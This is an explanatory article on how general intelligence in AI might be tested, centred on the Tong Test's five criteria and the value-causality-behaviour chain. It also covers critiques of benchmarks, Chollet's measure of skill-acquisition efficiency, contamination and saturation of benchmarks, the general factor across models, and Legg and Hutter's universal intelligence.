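# Testing for general intelligence by self-set tasks, values, causal understanding and embodiment

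## The Tong Test and the five criteria it proposes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is competent across the range of tasks people handle, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on a sharper definition. Some define AGI by test scores, others by a system's inner workings or its economic effect, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper by a large group of researchers, takes the mind of a well-educated adult as its standard. That standard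 would suggest using psychological tests to identify AGI, while OpenAI's definition would require evidence from workplaces and payrolls.

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test for AGI. "Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general". The proposal starts from the view that success on tasks chosen in advance cannot establish general intelligence, however many tasks there are. The test would place a system in a simulated world with objects and people, such as a home, and observe both how well it carries out tasks and what it does when nobody has given it one. The paper calls what happens in such a setting "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions", or DEPSI. The test has five criteria: a capacity for unlimited tasks, tasks the system sets itself, values that agree with human ones, an understanding of causes, and a body, physical or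 simulated.

### Earlier tests of machine intelligence

The best-known test of machine intelligence is the Imitation Game, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. As The NESS's *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) recounts, Turing thought the question "can machines think" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a practical one. An evaluator exchanges text messages with two hidden parties, a human and a machine, and may ask them anything. If the evaluator cannot tell which is which, the machine passes.

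Peng and colleagues have several objections to the Turing test. It yields only a pass or a fail and does not measure how much of any ability a machine has. The result depends on what the judge happens to know. Chatbots have passed using response strategies designed for the purpose, which Peng and colleagues consider a long way from real intelligence. Their main objection is that the test takes place entirely in language, so the machine never has to perceive a room or act in one. An experimenter could meet the first two objections in part by using many judges and reporting how often the machine fools them. The chatbots are a more serious problem because, if Peng and colleagues are right about them, a machine can pass without being intelligent. The objection about language matters only if general intelligence needs perception and action, which is itself one of the five criteria. Peng and colleagues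 do keep the human interaction in Turing's design. They want people to enter the simulated world, through virtual-reality headsets or ordinary screens, and deal with the machine there.

Most AI testing has instead used benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, served as a benchmark for the single task of identifying what is in a picture. Later benchmarks combined several tasks. GLUE, from 2018, required systems to judge single sentences, detect paraphrases, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. Google introduced BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark with more than 200 tasks for language models. OpenAI then tested its model GPT-4 on exams written for people, including the American bar exam and the SAT. Other groups built simulated houses where an agent can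 move around and handle objects, but the designers still chose the agent's tasks in advance.

In the view of Peng and colleagues, adding more tasks did not change the basic approach. They distinguish two kinds of generality. An ordinary AI system generalises over data. For example, after learning from some photographs of dogs, it can recognise dogs in new photographs. AGI would have to generalise over tasks and behave sensibly in situations that neither its makers nor its testers foresaw. Their argument against lists of tasks starts from the point that a longer list does not obviously measure this ability.

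### Origins of the proposal

The paper has ten authors. The first, Yujia Peng, is a psychologist at Peking University. The last, Song-Chun Zhu, became known for his work in computer vision and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he founded in 2020. Both posts are listed in the authors' notes to Zhu and Peng's later book on the test, *TongTest*. The article went online in 2023, and *Engineering*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, printed it in March 2024. As a perspective article, it sets out a position and a design but reports no experiment. BIGAI has since put the design into practice. According to the institute's own timeline, *Latest Updates*, it launched a testing platform in April 2025 and a public website in March 2026, and a Beijing municipal standard for testing the visual abilities of general AI in homes took effect on 1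 September 2026.

Peng and colleagues wrote the paper in response to the generation of language models around GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Researchers who had tried an early version of GPT-4 reported "sparks" of AGI. Peng and colleagues disagreed. They granted that such models came close to human performance on text and could move between language tasks, but found that the models lacked any tendency to set tasks for themselves, a system of values from which such tasks could come, and a way to cope with the surprises of physical life.

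A companion paper from the same institute, *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023), makes the case against GPT-4 at greater length. Its title comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a computer feeds a detached brain the illusion of a normal life. Putnam held that the brain's words would not refer to real things, and Ma and colleagues say the same of language models, which learn only how words go with other words. To demonstrate this, they had two GPT-4 sessions talk to each other, starting from the remark that it was hot that day. Within a few turns the two were thanking each other repeatedly, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the lack of any connection between words and things. But this was only one conversation, and the assistants' training in courtesy and lack of a topic might well be enough to explain it.

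They also point to exam results. GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam, yet it got only 23% on the mathematics in a set of problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, or 28% when it reasoned step by step. They suspect it relied on memorization rather than reasoning. This criticism no longer describes AI in general well. OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the company's figure in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Exam results can't settle the separate complaint that language models wait for someone to give them a task, because an exam supplies the tasks.

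Ma and colleagues listed four characteristics of a generally intelligent agent. It can perform unlimited tasks, it generates new tasks within a context, it has a value system that underlies the generation of tasks, and it has a model of the world that shapes how it interacts with things. The Tong Test paper, which shares two authors with theirs, has nearly the same list but lists causal understanding and embodiment separately in place of the world model.

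Some of the Tong Test's ideas came from researchers outside Beijing. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies the measurement of intelligence, called in 2017 for a move from task-oriented to ability-oriented evaluation. A task-oriented benchmark measures how well a system does on its tasks, while an ability-oriented evaluation uses such results to estimate underlying abilities, such as vision or reasoning, that should carry over to other tasks. Peng and colleagues cite his review and propose estimating values as well as abilities. They also align their platform with the "embodied Turing test" that Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed in 2023, a version of Turing's test that includes perception and action.

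The Tong Test borrows two ideas from psychology: testing children against developmental milestones, and Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory, which divides human intelligence into practical, creative and analytical parts. It maps these parts onto embodiment, self-drive and causal understanding. The mapping doesn't cover value alignment or the requirement of infinite tasks, so those two criteria need other support.

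The institute that developed the criteria is also building an agent of the kind they describe. In the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu describes TongTong, a simulated little girl who lives in virtual environments and acts on desires and goals from her own value system. He says her intelligence, as measured by the Tong Test, is at the level of a three- or four-year-old child. This overlap does not make the criteria wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether each one is necessary for general intelligence or only for this design.

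Peng and colleagues present the Tong Test as standardised, quantitative and objective. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel was cautious about how much any such test can deliver. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, he welcomed standard environments for trying out unfinished systems but would treat them as "useful tools to play with". In his view, general intelligence is not a well-defined quantity that the right instrument could measure, as temperature is.

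### The five criteria and the chain that joins them

The criterion of infinite tasks concerns the range of tasks a system can handle. People often deal with situations nobody listed for them beforehand, and Peng and colleagues hold that a system limited to a fixed set of tasks, however large, cannot match this ability.

Self-driven task generation means the system decides what to do next without detailed instructions. The Tong Test gives examples of places where instructions can't cover every situation, such as a home with small children, a care clinic for the elderly, or a city after an earthquake.

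Value alignment requires the system to have its own values, meaning preferences that persist from task to task, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition. It needs these because its tasks come from them. Its values must also agree with those of human society.

Causal understanding means knowing what would happen if one took a certain action, under both physical and social laws. The Tong Test paper criticizes existing tests for examining it mostly through written questions and answers.

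Embodiment means perceiving and acting through a body in a world that responds. The body may be a robot or a simulated figure, and it need not look human. Peng and colleagues require embodiment for a largely practical reason. They argue that the purpose of AGI is to serve people, so it must be able to take part in their lives and work.

The "value-causality-behaviour chain" connects the five criteria. Peng and colleagues explain it with a hungry monkey and some bananas. Hunger acts as a value and gives rise to the task of getting bananas to eat. Causal facts then limit the ways of doing it. The bananas are out of reach, and given gravity and the strength of its legs, the monkey cannot jump two metres straight up to pick one. It can climb the tree, and this behaviour completes the chain. Peng and colleagues also give the example of a person clearing a messy table. A liking for tidiness, the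 person's own or somebody else's, produces the task, the laws of physics determine which ways of stacking things will hold, and the person then clears the table.

The chain explains the paper's objection to conventional benchmarks. Because the designer supplies the task, an observer can see how the system behaves and copes with causal constraints, but not whether it would have found anything to do by itself. The chain also connects the demand for infinite tasks to the other criteria. An agent that derives its tasks from its values and surroundings will meet new tasks as long as the surroundings keep changing, so no fixed list can cover them all. The body puts the agent in a world where its behaviour has consequences.

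The chain is weaker as evidence. Peng and colleagues suggest that it "may be the root of intelligence phenomena", and support this with examples. A monkey does get its tasks from its needs, but it does not follow that anything intelligent must. A system that receives its goal from a person can still understand the obstacles to that goal and find a way past them. A critic could say that intelligence is only this ability, and that hunger and the love of tidiness belong to motivation. Much of the dispute over the Tong Test is about whether the first link of the chain is part of what the test should measure.

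### A household scene

Peng and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an AGI whose job is to serve a family at home. In one example, a baby sits crying on the floor, and a hundred-dollar bill has fallen near a spilled cup of coffee. In another, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. Together, these examples show what the test looks for, because the AGI has to decide what to do without being asked.

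The authors wonder whether the system would ignore the baby because its training never covered crying babies. To help, it would have to prefer a comforted baby to a distressed one. It would also need some idea of why the baby is crying, since food will not help a baby who is in pain, and some way to reach the child or fetch a parent. The authors also worry that the system will treat the bill as rubbish. A damp piece of paper beside a puddle looks like rubbish, and a system that knows how to clean floors but not what money is would do harm by throwing the bill away.

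The cup at the edge of the table is a way to observe the agent's values. If the agent moves the cup to a safer place without a prompt, Peng and colleagues would count this as a sign that it values safety. It would not be proof, since an agent with a habit of pushing objects towards the middle of tables would also move the cup.

"The Tong Test" also gives the example of a small child who asks for sharp scissors to play with. A system that only follows instructions would hand them over, so values matter even when someone else sets the task.

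### Claims of AGI in September 2026

How to recognise AGI became a practical question when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He left it to users to decide whether they agreed (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that his new post did not mention that standard.

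Brockman partly explained what he meant in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He also called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that most people's threshold for it would fall around Astra, the model before it or the one after it. Earlier in the interview, he had praised Turing for replacing an ill-defined question with a test.

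On 10 September the AGI Society, a research organisation, reviewed both men's statements and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, and noted that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

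## Why success on a list of tasks may not show general intelligence

Other researchers share Peng and colleagues' doubt that a list of tasks can show general intelligence, but for different reasons. Some of their arguments would rule out any test made of tasks, while others would rule out only tests that developers can prepare for.

### The counting argument

Peng and colleagues ask how many tasks a system must perform to count as general. They suggest that if 100 tasks are too few, so are 101, and that if N tasks are not enough, neither are N + 1.

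The argument starts from the undisputed premise that a system able to do only one task is not general. The second premise is that learning one more task never makes such a system general. Applying this premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that no finite number of tasks is enough. According to Peng and colleagues, people are different because they can perform infinitely many tasks.

This reasoning has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap, yet heaps exist. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but they usually conclude that "heap" is a vague word with no sharp boundary, not that a heap must contain infinitely many grains.

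The same reasoning applies to losing abilities. A generally intelligent person who loses the ability to fold a napkin is still generally intelligent. Repeating this step often enough implies that a person who can do nothing at all is still generally intelligent. A principle with both of these consequences is a poor guide to where generality begins.

Peng and colleagues could reply that their conclusion is not absurd, because people can do infinitely many tasks. But a system can do infinitely many tasks without being general. A calculator with unlimited memory could add infinitely many pairs of numbers, and on a strict count each sum is a separate task. Generality depends on how much the tasks differ and whether anyone could have prepared the system for them, which counting the tasks does not measure.

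General intelligence is also different from the evidence for it. A doctor can infer an infection from a few symptoms, even though no number of symptoms is itself an infection. Similarly, results on 100 tasks might be good evidence of an ability that extends far beyond them.

The counting argument therefore shows only that "general" is vague. One way to deal with this is to treat generality as a matter of degree, as Chollet (2019) does in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rather than as something a system either has or lacks. The Tong Test's five levels fit this view better than the counting argument does. Peng and colleagues' point about unforeseen situations is a better reason to distrust lists, and Chollet discusses such situations in much more detail.

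### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that a developer can improve a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. Either can work without making the system any better at handling new situations, so skill at a known task is not evidence of that wider ability.

Chess shows how built-in knowledge can let a machine succeed at a task without general intelligence. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need most of human reasoning to play chess well, because human players use planning, memory and several kinds of learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a search program and knowledge that its engineers had supplied. Its methods were useful only for similar board games.

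To show what data can do, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with a suitable action for each. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, although it would have almost no ability to generalise. He also cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. After OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

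Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. A machine may play well because its engineers used their own general ability to design it for chess.

Chollet concludes that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure adjusts for three things. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before training. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives during training, so repeating something it has already learned adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what the training examples required. In simplified form, each task contributes:

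skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula weights each task by its value to the tester and averages over all the tasks in a chosen range. It also accounts for how likely the system is to succeed, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower.

To define these quantities, Chollet uses the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that can produce this solution when it has X to work from. If M is the system before training and T is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples, then:

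priors = [H(S) − H(S | M)] ÷ H(S)

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T, M) ÷ H(S)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples, taken together. Experience is how much each piece of training data reduces what remains to be found, summed over all the pieces and again divided by H(S).

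A small example from Chollet's paper shows why the simplest program that fits the training data may fail on new data. A program that must label points on a line as true or false is trained on two points, −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest programs that fit both points labels only points above zero as true. It gets the next point, −0.1, wrong, because the correct label is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

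Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill at a task. For both, priors are 0.1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.8, but one system needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 0.7. The measure divides the difficulty by priors plus experience, which gives 2 for the quicker learner and 1 for the slower one, while an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score.

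Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet instead created a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the test-taker works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to compare small numbers, which people have from birth according to one theory in developmental psychology.

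The definition is open to dispute. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning. An experienced doctor may learn new skills more slowly than a student and still be much better at diagnosing patients. Someone who wants to employ a machine will also care more about what it can do now than about how much training data it needed. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when a system is only wanted for a fixed task, and he does not present his definition as the only valid one.

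Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a task through training data or built-in knowledge. This point holds even for someone who rejects his definition of intelligence, but it has less force against a very broad set of tasks. Developing thousands of unrelated skills separately would take far more work than developing one, and at some point a general ability becomes the more plausible explanation of success. Chollet replies that developers know the tasks in a published collection and can prepare for all of them, so he wants tests whose tasks neither the system nor its developers have seen. Such a test could still be a list of tasks if the list stayed secret.

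### Whether a dataset can stand for a general ability

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. An arithmetic test written in difficult English, for example, may measure reading instead. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that the best-known AI benchmarks lack construct validity when researchers treat them as measures of general ability.

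Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads back outside. Raji and colleagues apply the comparison to claims about general vision and language ability, and set AGI aside. If their argument works for vision, it should work at least as well for AGI, which covers far more.

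Any dataset is a limited selection, made by particular people in a particular place. To make it represent a general ability, they would need to choose tasks systematically, using some theory of what the ability consists of. The makers of the major benchmarks mostly used what was available. A high score therefore shows that a system can do the selected tasks, but gives no clear reason to expect that it can do others.

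Their two main examples are GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward file formats. The final set left out much of how context affects meaning. ImageNet took its categories from an existing database of English words, and they range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

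These choices matter because companies make large claims based on the scores. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this an important milestone toward general AI. Four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks were forms of question answering.

Raji and colleagues do not think more tasks would solve the problem, because the list would still be incomplete. They would use benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broader abilities by other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or giving it inputs designed to make it fail.

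But a limited selection can represent something much larger. A poll of a thousand people can measure opinion in a country of millions because the pollster knows who belongs to the population and chooses people from it at random. GLUE and ImageNet had neither a defined population of tasks nor a fair way of choosing from one. Better design might correct this serious fault, at least for abilities whose limits people can agree on. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, takes this more hopeful view and offers a checklist for making tests more valid.

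Recent evidence suggests that benchmarks still commonly fail to measure the abilities they are meant to test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical results, and compared how the others ranked the models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should agree more with one another than with those of knowledge benchmarks, but often they did not. In a smaller group of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

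One benchmark, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

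### Leaked answers and practice for the test

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many published tests and their answers are also available. If the training text included a test's questions and answers, which is called contamination, the model may be able to repeat the answers without being able to work them out. A high score on a published test may therefore come from memory.

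Developers can also fit a system too closely to a test without any leak, by training it on similar questions or by testing many versions and reporting the best one. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews evidence of both problems. One cited study found that selective reporting by companies had distorted Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Others found that scores could change sharply when researchers reworded questions or replaced the names in arithmetic problems. Changing a name doesn't change the arithmetic, so the models' scores probably depended partly on familiar wording. These studies date from 2025 or earlier and provide little evidence of how large the effect is in newer models.

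Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, still wants to judge AGI by its competence at real work, but borrows methods from data science to keep training and test material apart. In an "out-of-time" test, a developer trains a system only on text from before a certain date, then checks whether it can produce something that people created later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin. That paper solved a problem by combining earlier research and needed no laboratory. In another test, the developer removes all material on a subject in one language from the training data, then asks the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language.

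If these methods work, contamination is a fault in how researchers run tests and no reason to give up testing by tasks. But the methods are hard to apply. The Bitcoin paper appeared in 2008, so the test would require a new model trained only on older text, and outside researchers could not use it to test an existing model. Writing new questions and keeping them secret is easier, but the protection weakens with use. Hawkins points out that competitors who submit many attempts to a hidden test can compromise it, since every score gives them a little information about the answers.

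### Saturated and faulty tests

Two well-known benchmarks have recently run into different difficulties. One is FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same error rate, and the early system had answered every faulty problem correctly without receiving credit, its real score would have been below 50%.

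Epoch now considers the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines saturation in terms of this loss of spread between models of the same period. Unless the answers had leaked, the FrontierMath result is good evidence that systems became much better at very hard mathematics, but it does not show how good they now are at harder problems or at other kinds of work.

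AI researchers have long complained that critics stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet answers that the intelligence belonged to the engineers who built the machine. This is convincing for Deep Blue, whose engineers wrote chess knowledge into the program. It is less convincing for a system that solves unfamiliar mathematical problems its engineers could not have solved, although Chollet could still ask how much the system had been trained on similar problems.

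The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was itself flawed. It tests whether models can repair errors in real software by running checks on their repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems made up a little over a quarter of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems were flawed. The audit found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. OpenAI's 2026 audits also found faulty problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

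Faulty checks make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, so nobody can say whether a model's true ability was above or below its score without knowing the size of each effect. OpenAI's verdict needed independent confirmation because the company sells some of the models that the benchmark ranks, and in September 2026 Epoch also rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed. People could therefore learn very little from small differences between the models' scores, especially near the top, though these flaws don't show that the models were bad at programming.

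### Inferring untested abilities from tested ones

People who defend testing by tasks can accept that every list is incomplete, because performance on some tasks can be evidence of performance on others. A driving examiner, for example, watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and judges how well they will drive on roads they have never seen. Intelligence tests for people rely on a similar inference, which is supported by a great deal of evidence.

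In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He explained this by a single factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores. A vocabulary test therefore gives some information about how well a person will solve spatial puzzles, and a varied set of tests gives more.

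Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Krakauer found that it accounted for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. This seems to support task-based testing, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

However, Krakauer distinguishes a statistical regularity from a capacity that causes it. A general factor summarises how scores vary together, and several causes can produce the same pattern. Psychologists still argue about the cause in people. For language models, some obvious possible causes have nothing to do with general intelligence.

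Models released in 2019 did badly on nearly everything and models released in 2025 did well on nearly everything, so any two tests will appear to agree if a study includes both groups. Krakauer also notes that models learn from overlapping text and that companies try to improve their models' scores on the benchmarks they know about, often several at once. People who take intelligence tests, by contrast, are not successive versions of a product, and testers assume they have not practised.

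Model size is another possible cause. Larger models, which have more adjustable numbers, tend to do better on most tests. Kearns argues that the general factor found in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. Ilić and Gignac found that their own factor rose with size, though with diminishing returns. They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, the knowledge and skill a model has already acquired.

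The results from Desai and colleagues fit more than one explanation. Benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge may rank models alike because a single general ability drives performance on both, which would support the defenders, or because the tests do not measure reasoning and knowledge separately. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate out a dominant general ability, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

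The pattern also may not last. On the same four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the general factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. Models may be becoming more specialised, but the later figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

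A correlation between test scores across many models is also a weak guide to how an unusual model will perform. Someone who knew only how human chess players perform on other tests would have badly misjudged Deep Blue's other abilities. A developer can build a machine that is excellent at one thing and useless at everything else, and a machine tuned to all the popular benchmarks might similarly fail on tasks outside them.

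The defenders can answer part of this by checking their predictions. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as contributing to ability and allows for errors in the tests. He used results from a public leaderboard to estimate abilities from some tasks, then predicted scores on tasks he had held back. His predictions were more accurate than those of a rival method based on the relation between scale and performance. This is evidence that inference to untested tasks can work for machines, at least when those tasks resemble the tested ones.

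Success on one kind of task does not automatically carry over to tasks of a different kind. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness, but that would not mean a fit person could survive on Venus. The correlations between language-model scores come from written tests, so they cannot show how a model would handle a crying baby or a cup about to fall off a table. Researchers would have to test many systems on both kinds of task to find out whether the results agree. They would also need to describe the whole range of tasks so that they could draw a fair sample from it, which Peng and colleagues try to do by generating tasks inside a simulated world.

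## How an unlimited space of tasks is defined and sampled

To draw a fair sample of tasks, a tester needs an exact definition of a task and a way to generate examples of it. Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of situations, one to start from and one to reach:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each φ is a set of states. A state, s, is a complete description of the simulated world at one moment, down to the position of every spoon. The set contains every state with certain features:

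φ = {s : f₁(s) = t₁, f₂(s) = t₂, …, f_k(s) = t_k}

Each f is a feature, such as the distance between two objects, and each t is the value that feature must have. There are k features. Peng and colleagues use sets because a complicated world rarely returns to exactly the same state, so a task that required one exact state would be almost impossible to repeat.

The task of filling an empty cup, for example, can be defined with two features. Let f₁ be how full the cup is, from 0 to 1, and f₂ the surface it stands on. The initial set contains every state in which f₁ = 0 and f₂ = table, and the target set contains every state in which f₁ = 1 and f₂ = table. Neither feature concerns the rest of the room, so an agent can succeed whether or not the curtains are open, and even if it floods the kitchen while filling the cup. To rule out flooding, the tester must add a feature for the amount of water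 on the floor and require it to be 0. The tester has to think of everything that should stay unchanged, which is difficult for a whole household.

Social tasks have the same form. Peng and colleagues divide a state into a physical part, such as where an object is, and a social part, which contains each agent's beliefs about the physical part as probabilities. Suppose Anna's keys are on the shelf, but she thinks they are probably in the drawer. Let f₁ be where the keys are and f₂ the place Anna considers most likely. At the start, f₁ = shelf and f₂ = drawer. In the target set, both equal shelf. The keys have to end up where they began, so the agent must change Anna's belief, perhaps by telling her or pointing. If the target required only that her belief be correct, the agent could put the keys in the drawer instead.

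The reverse task, in which Anna starts with a true belief and ends with a false one, also fits the definition, so the definition covers deceiving people as well as helping them. A tester needs something else, such as values, to tell the two apart. Scoring is also harder than with the cup. The simulator can store a simulated Anna's beliefs, but if a real person plays her through a headset, the tester has to infer her belief from what she says and does.

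Some tasks are hard to define by a start and a finish. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, also count maintaining a goal state despite disturbances as a task. The Tong Test's definition can include a task of this kind, such as keeping a toddler away from the stairs for an hour, only if the state contains a record of the past hour. Thórisson and colleagues also allow for degrees of success, whereas a set of target states alone gives only success or failure. In their example, an agent gains 10 points when it reaches a goal and loses a point for each step before that, so a shorter route scores higher.

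### From a room to a space of tasks

The Tong Test describes scenes using parse graphs and fluents, which software can vary. A parse graph breaks a scene into its parts and records their spatial, temporal and causal relations. In a kitchen, for example, it might record that a table supports a cup and that opening the tap makes water flow. A fluent is a property that changes over time, such as how full the cup is or whether the tap is open.

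If each fluent is an axis, a point in what Peng and colleagues call "fluent space" gives every fluent a value. With only the cup and the tap, (0, closed) is an empty cup and a closed tap, and the task of filling the cup is a move from there to (1, closed). Each point is a specific scene that the simulator can build, and the sets in the formal definition determine which resulting states count as success.

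To generate a task, the platform picks a combination of objects, fluent values and actions, then builds a matching 3D scene by sampling plausible room layouts and placing the objects in them. It can also use the parse graph to divide a task into subtasks, such as carrying the cup to the tap. Peng and colleagues want the platform to generate new scenes for every test, so that an agent can't succeed by practicing on old ones. They judge a task's complexity by how much of the physical and social state the agent has to manipulate. Pressing a button is among the simplest tasks, and making a tool for another task is much more complex.

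Continuous fluents make the number of tasks infinite. Filling a cup to 50%, to 50.5% and to 51% are three different tasks under the definition, and there is always another level in between. But like the calculator's endless sums, these tasks add little variety, since they test little more than pouring. Combining objects gives more variety. A library of 200 objects allows about 2.5 billion sets of five, though many would give the agent little to do except pick things up and put them down.

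### Averaging over every computable environment

Simulated homes share the same physics and much the same furniture. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed a far wider range, which includes every environment that a computer program can describe. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

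Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a three-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations that fit what they have observed. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A basic program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments.

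Nobody can compute Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, an agent can interact with each environment forever, and K, like Chollet's measure, depends on finding a shortest program. No general method can find one, because some of the shorter programs it would have to rule out never stop running, and no method can identify all of those.

Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians use a finite set of tests. But if passing those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

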